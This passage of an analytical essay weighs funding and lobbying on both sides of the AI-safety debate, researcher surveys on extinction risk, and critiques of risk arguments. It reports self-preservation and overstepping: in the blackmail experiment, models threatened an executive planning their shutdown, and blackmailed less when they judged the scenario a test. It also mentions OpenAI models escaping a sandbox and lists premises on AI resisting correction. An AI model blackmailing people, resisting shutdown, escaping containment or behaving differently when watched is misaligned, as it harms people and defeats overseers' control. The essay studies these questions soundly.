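All these comparisons assume that industry and the safety movement are separate camps, but Anthropic doesn't fit neatly into either. It gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026). A company spokesperson said the July money could not be used to influence elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own to the lead Public First committee, and several employees gave six-figure sums, according to Transformer.

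Anthropic also does its own lobbying. It spent $1.6 million in the first quarter of 2026, up from $360,000 a year earlier, while OpenAI spent $1 million and Meta $7.1 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). It then spent nearly $2 million in the second quarter, partly on AI safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). If this counts as safety lobbying, Anthropic spent about eleven times as much in six months as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund did in all of 2025, but only half of what Meta spent in the first quarter.

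In *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), the Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns for stricter election finance rules, counts Anthropic as part of the industry. It adds Anthropic's donations to those of Andreessen, Horowitz and OpenAI's leaders, for a total of more than $180 million in political giving before the midterms. On that view, the contest between Public First and Leading the Future is between rival companies. Citation Needed's *Public First* notes that critics suspect Anthropic of backing rules that would help its business. A company can, however, sincerely want a rule that also benefits it.

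An older objection to the picture of corporate lobbyists against small safety groups came from inside the effective altruist community. After an advocate contrasted the movement's small staff with 299 corporate lobbyists, someone with experience of Washington replied that in 2024 several lobbyists at one firm had worked for OpenAI and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund at the same time, so some of both sides' money was going to the same places. The advocate answered that he was not using the number to measure influence. He argued that with 299 people watching Congress, the industry was almost certain to notice any bill that threatened it.

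That answer is reasonable, and sharing a lobbying firm shows only that two clients hired the same people. Shared funders are a more serious problem for the image, and Anthropic's share offering is likely to make them more common. The company sold about $81 billion of stock to the public in November 2026 and was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after the first day of trading, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Employees and early investors, including Moskovitz and Tallinn, can now expect to sell their shares much more easily, though insiders usually have to wait some months. At that valuation, a donation of 0.1 per cent of the company would be worth $1.75 billion, more than the total in Weiss-Blatt's count.

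Such gifts would make the safety movement far richer, but they might not help it much in Congress. American donors can deduct gifts to a 501(c)(3) from their taxable income but not gifts to a 501(c)(4), so the tax rules favour research over lobbying. The new money would also come from people whose fortunes depend, at least until they sell, on the share price of an AI company, which would make it harder to define what "industry outspends safety" means.

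### Whose money needs explaining

Some effective altruists also complain that the coverage is unfair. In 2024, Politico reported that tech companies were spending tens of millions of dollars to block strict AI rules. One reader objected that the reporter treated industry lobbying as normal, while his earlier work on effective altruist money had made philanthropy seem strange and perhaps sinister. The complaint is about tone, since Politico investigated both.

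Most readers know whose interests a Meta lobbyist represents, but few know who pays for a policy fellow or a think tank's report. That is a reason to treat industry and safety movement spending somewhat differently, and it makes Weiss-Blatt's interest in hidden funding reasonable. But the industry hides its purposes too. Sludge found that most of Leading the Future's early advertisements about candidates didn't mention AI, and Build American AI presents its campaigning as a grassroots effort.

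The industry's spending is good evidence against the claim that safety donors dominate Washington, but it doesn't answer a request that they be open about their funding, because a small donor can disclose as easily as a large one. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* shows that some people on the safety side accept this. The article also criticises the industry side, because Brockman's donations in a "personal capacity" let OpenAI say it is staying out of the midterms.

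Public First has the weaker record on this point. By the end of September, its super PACs had received more than $24 million, about four-fifths of their money, from Public First Action, which doesn't have to name its donors. Anthropic had given only $20 million that could have gone to elections, so at least $4 million must have come from people or companies the public can't identify.

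## Is the risk real whoever pays to study it?

Even if both sides disclosed everything, one of Adelstein's claims would still need checking. In his direct reply to Weiss-Blatt and Sacks, he told Roytburg that AI developers themselves see a few-per-cent chance of human extinction, but Roytburg's article gives no source for the figure. The nearest evidence is a large survey of AI researchers. Weiss-Blatt has criticised that survey since at least February 2024, when Howell and Jarvis (2024) interviewed her about it in *Follow the Funding of AI Doom*.

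### What AI researchers expect

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run the survey four times since 2016. For the 2023 round, it wrote to about 20,000 people, everyone it could reach who had recently published in any of six leading AI venues, and paid those who took part. About 15% responded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the answers of these 2,778 researchers.

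Respondents estimated the probability that machines able to outperform people at every task would have "extremely bad" long-run effects, such as human extinction. Each also answered one of three randomly assigned questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% on three of the four questions and 10% on the other.

| What the question asked about | Answers | Share giving 10% or more |
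|---|---|---|
| Extinction or similar disempowerment caused by AI advances | 1,321 | 47% |
| The same outcome, caused by human inability to control AI | 661 | 51% |
| The same outcome caused by AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 41% |
| "Extremely bad" long-run effects | 2,704 | 38% |

This roughly supports Adelstein, though the respondents included academics as well as company developers, and they were estimating something broader than extinction. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, answered the main objections in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025 and conceded that literal extinction may be only a small part of what respondents had in mind.

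The answers were also inconsistent. The question about losing control of AI drew slightly higher estimates than the general one, when it should have drawn lower ones because losing control is only one way that AI could cause such a catastrophe.

Grace's FAQ addresses critics in general. One complaint is that only a handful of people answered the extinction questions. This is somewhat fair for the 2022 survey, when two versions got 149 and 162 answers, but in 2023 more than 2,600 people answered one of the three.

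The response rate is a more serious problem. Of those who answered, 58% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, but that 58% is only 8 or 9% of the people invited. If researchers with that view were twice as likely to respond as everyone else, the true share would be about 41%, and the median would fall below 5%.

Grace has good evidence against a distortion that large. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and 95% of the people who answered any question reached the end of the survey. Respondents who had barely thought about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median as the whole group.

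That last comparison can't detect sceptics who saw the questions and refused to answer. One was Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he complained that many questions took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective" and that some told respondents to assume machines would one day outperform people at everything. Grace mentions a tiny informal poll in which such refusals might account for a tenth of non-respondents. If the other non-respondents resemble the people who answered, including these sceptics would lower the 58% only to about 53%.

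The same Scientific American article quotes Weiss-Blatt as saying that more people were reconsidering "letting effective altruism set the agenda" for the industry and its regulation. Grace was answering researchers who suspected that effective altruist funders had influenced the survey's questions. She said the charge of being effective altruists was "probably hard to head off", and pointed to her essay on the arguments against AI causing extinction. This is the nearest thing to a direct reply to Weiss-Blatt about the survey. Grace later wrote in the FAQ that such work easily finds funding, so she has little reason to please anyone. That fairly answers the charge of slanted results, but it also suggests that donors are keen to pay for research on this question.

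Since the press has already reported who funds AI Impacts, more disclosure would change little. The remaining dispute is whether the survey estimates are informative. Dietterich doubts that most respondents carry out a careful risk analysis. Grace agrees that the numbers are rough, but says they disprove the common belief that nobody working in AI is worried.

Other surveys give both of them some support. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which the median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at 3%. The FAQ mentions a group whose estimates of the chance of extinction fell almost a millionfold when the question included examples of very rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1-in-X". Grace thinks it is premature to rely on a result this extreme when, as far as she knows, researchers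 have seen it only once.

In the 2023 survey, 55% of respondents said that people's concerns about future AI risks come to a large extent or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. That result supports Weiss-Blatt more than the survey's best-known one does, but 70% of respondents also wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority.

### Warnings from inside the companies

A researcher risks nothing by guessing anonymously in a survey, but in 2026 many people who build AI put their names to warnings. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that in July more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling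 with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly backed him, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%, and said Anthropic had no plan for controlling systems far more capable than people.

AI companies pay these people's salaries, so donor funding can't directly explain their warnings, but it may have contributed indirectly. Hubinger worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute before he joined Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy has funded both that institute and the training programmes that lead to such jobs. Donors may therefore have helped people who already feared extinction get jobs in which the public listens to them. This explanation is reasonable for Hubinger and the two other Anthropic safety researchers who supported Coxon, but weaker for a letter with 1,100 signatures from several companies. However, the letter asked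 for tools to slow AI down, which people can support without holding a particular estimate of extinction risk.

Axios reported that many people took Hubinger's post, which came weeks before Anthropic sold shares to the public, for either a blunder or "fear marketing." The marketing theory competes with the donor theory because it attributes the alarm to the company's pursuit of profit. For it to be true, Anthropic must have wanted investors to hear that it had no plan for controlling its future products.

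Coxon's critics also complained about what he left out. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, objected that he didn't tell people what to do about the risk. That would be a fault in a campaign, but it has no bearing on whether he is right. The Daily Wire's *Only a few people win from AI hysteria* objected, more relevantly, that Coxon never explained how hacking would lead to the destruction of humanity, though it accepted that AI agents can hack websites and blackmail employees. It also speculated about an ulterior motive and brought up Coxon's age, 27, but neither is evidence about whether hacking could have that result.

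The size of a warning's audience is not evidence for or against the risk. Lichtenberg notes that Coxon's post drew more than 100 million views, while a nearly identical one by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024, drew 6.1 million. He suggests that anger about data centres had made the public more receptive to Coxon's post, and that a belief can spread simply because people keep hearing it, whether or not it is true.

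Even if every signatory listed past grants and present shareholdings, readers would still need to know what evidence the insiders are relying on. Employees may have seen unreleased systems that justify more alarm than the public record does, but outsiders couldn't check this. If the insiders are relying on published research, their jobs add little weight to their warnings.

### The blackmail experiment

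Anthropic published the best-known piece of that research in June 2025. The study tested models for "agentic misalignment", in which an AI system acting on its own deliberately works against the organisation that uses it. The researchers gave each model control of an email account at a fictional company. The model could learn from the emails that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down that afternoon. Nobody told the models to use the affair, but Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

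In her review of *The AI Doc*, Weiss-Blatt attributed this result to heavy pressure and hundreds of prompts. She is right that the behaviour didn't appear spontaneously in ordinary use. The film's interviewee said the model had learned it "on its own", which is true in a narrower sense, because the researchers designed the situation but did not tell the model to make threats.

Anthropic had been open about much of this. *Is AI really trying to escape human control and blackmail people?* quotes Anthropic's description of an earlier version of the test, in which "the model's only options were blackmail or accepting its replacement". The June study listed similar limits. Its researchers had forced a choice between failure and harm and placed the important clues unnaturally close together, and they knew of no such case in real use.

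Defenders of the study call it a stress test of what a model can do under bad conditions. Whether Weiss-Blatt's objection succeeds therefore depends on what someone uses the study to prove. The chance of blackmail in real use is roughly the chance that a model meets such a situation, multiplied by the chance that it then resorts to blackmail. The experiment measured only the second chance, in a situation the researchers had searched for. If they had tried 300 prompts and only one had produced blackmail, 96% of the time, the average rate across all the prompts would be about 0.3%. The 96% would then be useless as an estimate of everyday risk, but the experiment would still show that a model could resort to blackmail without being told to. Headlines such as Newstex's *AI models resort to blackmail when threatened* leave out that distinction.

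Some critics doubt even the more modest conclusion. Joseph Howley, a classicist at Columbia University, called the models "cooperative role-playing systems" and complained that press coverage of Anthropic's announcement indulged the fantasy that the models were a little dangerous. On this view, the model matched the scenario to a thriller plot and continued it. That would be reassuring only if models never treat a real situation as a story, because an email sent while playing a role can still harm someone.

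The role-playing problem also makes newer models hard to judge. In the 2025 study, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in about 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation seemed real, but in only 6.5% of those where it wrote that the situation might be a test. A later model that never uses blackmail in this experiment might have better values or just be better at recognising a test.

The July letter followed reports that two OpenAI models had escaped a sandbox, a sealed environment meant to keep a system away from other computers. If nobody was trying to provoke the escape, Weiss-Blatt's objection about engineered prompts doesn't apply to it. But a model can leave a sandbox while pursuing an ordinary task, so the escape is evidence of weak containment and not necessarily of hostility.

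Funding explains little here, because Anthropic is known to have run the blackmail study. The Internet Governance Project's *Did an AI application really bully a human* (2026) argues instead that safety researchers need to find danger, because dramatic results attract attention and keep the field funded. This version of the wider charge is a good reason to have sceptics repeat the experiments and to publish undramatic results too. Even then, people would disagree about how well behaviour in an artificial test predicts behaviour in actual use.

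### Whose predictions came true

Weiss-Blatt also judges the worried experts by what they once wanted to restrict. Legislators often measure an AI model by the number of arithmetic operations that went into training it. In her December 2024 article, she listed safety groups that had proposed limits existing models already exceeded. The Center for AI Safety had suggested banning openly released models above 10²³ operations. The International Center for Future Generations proposed a similar ban at 10²⁵, a hundred times higher, and the Future of Life Institute wanted strict regulation from the same point.

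Meta's Llama 2, which anyone could download and few people now consider dangerous, would have fallen under the lowest limit. Its largest version has 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and Meta trained it on 2 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, the training took 8.4 × 10²³ operations.

Weiss-Blatt wrote that all these proposals claimed passing the threshold would bring doom. That overstates most of them, because a legal limit can be a precaution. Someone who sees a 2% chance of disaster in a new class of models may want to restrict it, and should still expect no disaster 98% of the time. Llama 2's harmless record is therefore weak evidence about the size of the risk, but much better evidence about the downside of acting early, since the lowest limit would have kept a useful model from the public for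 no visible benefit.

Stop AI came closer to making a prediction. On its first website, the group warned of runaway self-improvement and doom from any model above 10²³ operations. It later proposed life imprisonment for breaking a limit of 10²⁵, which dozens of models had passed by December 2025, according to Weiss-Blatt. But she describes these volunteers as lacking the usual donors, so their mistake is weak evidence about the experts whom donors fund.

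*Yes, you should panic about AI* (Bregman, 2026) makes the opposite case, addressing sceptics of AI in general. Rutger Bregman, a Dutch historian, believed people who dismissed AI as hype until he compared their forecasts with those of the people they mocked. He cites an engineer who reviewed 26 predictions by Ed Zitron, a critic of the industry, and found all but one wrong. By contrast, Daniel Kokotajlo correctly predicted in 2021 that by 2026 AI agents would browse the web and carry out tasks, and that hundreds of millions of people would regularly talk to chatbots.

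Bregman also points to *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and others in which AI speeds up its own development and then kills most of humanity in 2030. In November 2026 the evaluation group METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the speed-up. Bregman concludes that the world is five months ahead of the scenario.

Bregman's comparison seriously weakens the claim that AI was about to stop improving. It gives less support to the claim that AI will kill people, and Bregman himself credits the worried experts with being right about "AI capabilities". Correct forecasts of a scenario's early steps make its later steps more credible only if the same reasoning supports both. Extending a graph can predict what a machine will be able to do, but not what it will try to do.

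He also compares one side's best forecaster with one of the other side's worst. A fairer test would score every dated prediction from both camps, including one from Connor Leahy of the campaign group ControlAI, who said he was not sure humanity would "get out of this decade". Bregman stresses that Kokotajlo had nothing to sell in 2021. But Kokotajlo worked at a small research nonprofit, and Weiss-Blatt would want the donors of such an organisation named. Naming them would not make his forecasts less accurate, or settle how much credit he has earned for those that haven't come due.

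### How good the arguments are

In 2026 Weiss-Blatt found academic support for her view that the arguments for AI existential risk are poorly reasoned. Her newsletter article *The Weak Foundations of AI Doomsday*, listed on Reletter, discusses *AI going rogue?*, a review by Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026). They searched two large databases of academic journals in September 2024 and found 233 entries on AI and existential risk. After removing duplicates and papers that did not fit their criteria, they read 81. The German research ministry paid for the work, so the usual suspicion about funding from donors or AI companies doesn't apply.

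They found bold claims with little support. Many papers treated AI as a rival to humans or assumed that it would become conscious. Few defined general intelligence clearly, and precise-looking probabilities were common. Almost none considered the chips, investment and politics that AI development depends on. One exception in the collection was the philosopher David Thorstad, who argued that physical limits and falling research productivity would prevent runaway growth. The speed-up that METR measured at Anthropic is some evidence against his argument, though a doubling is far less than runaway growth.

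Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that their databases don't contain every publication or every scientific view. They also note that writing outside peer-reviewed journals dominates this debate, so the 81 papers may not include the best arguments for the risk. Weak papers about conscious machines also don't refute arguments for the risk that have nothing to do with consciousness.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out an argument of that kind:

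- People can't fully specify what they want an AI system to do.
- Almost any goal gives a system reason to keep running and to gather resources, because both help it to achieve that goal.
- AI that improves itself could become far more capable than people in a short time.
- People who noticed that its goals were wrong and tried to correct it would meet resistance, and a system that much more capable would win.

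The philosophers use this as background and mostly answer objections from the media. One is that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, partly by encouraging hype and investment. They reply that investment in AI did grow, but that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the alarm. They name critics such as Timnit Gebru, Melanie Mitchell and Nick Clegg, so they are answering a related charge rather than Weiss-Blatt's. But their demand for proof of cause and effect also applies to her when she treats the movement's growing funding as the reason its ideas spread.

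Risto Uuk, the second author, works at the Future of Life Institute, and the paper lists this affiliation under his name. His employer's interest is a reason to check whether the paper treats its opponents fairly, but it isn't evidence about whether a capable system would resist correction. The blackmail experiment is some evidence that it might, at least in a situation designed to encourage resistance. The premise about rapid self-improvement has more support now than when Bareis and colleagues searched the databases, but nobody has yet observed AI improving itself without people directing the work.
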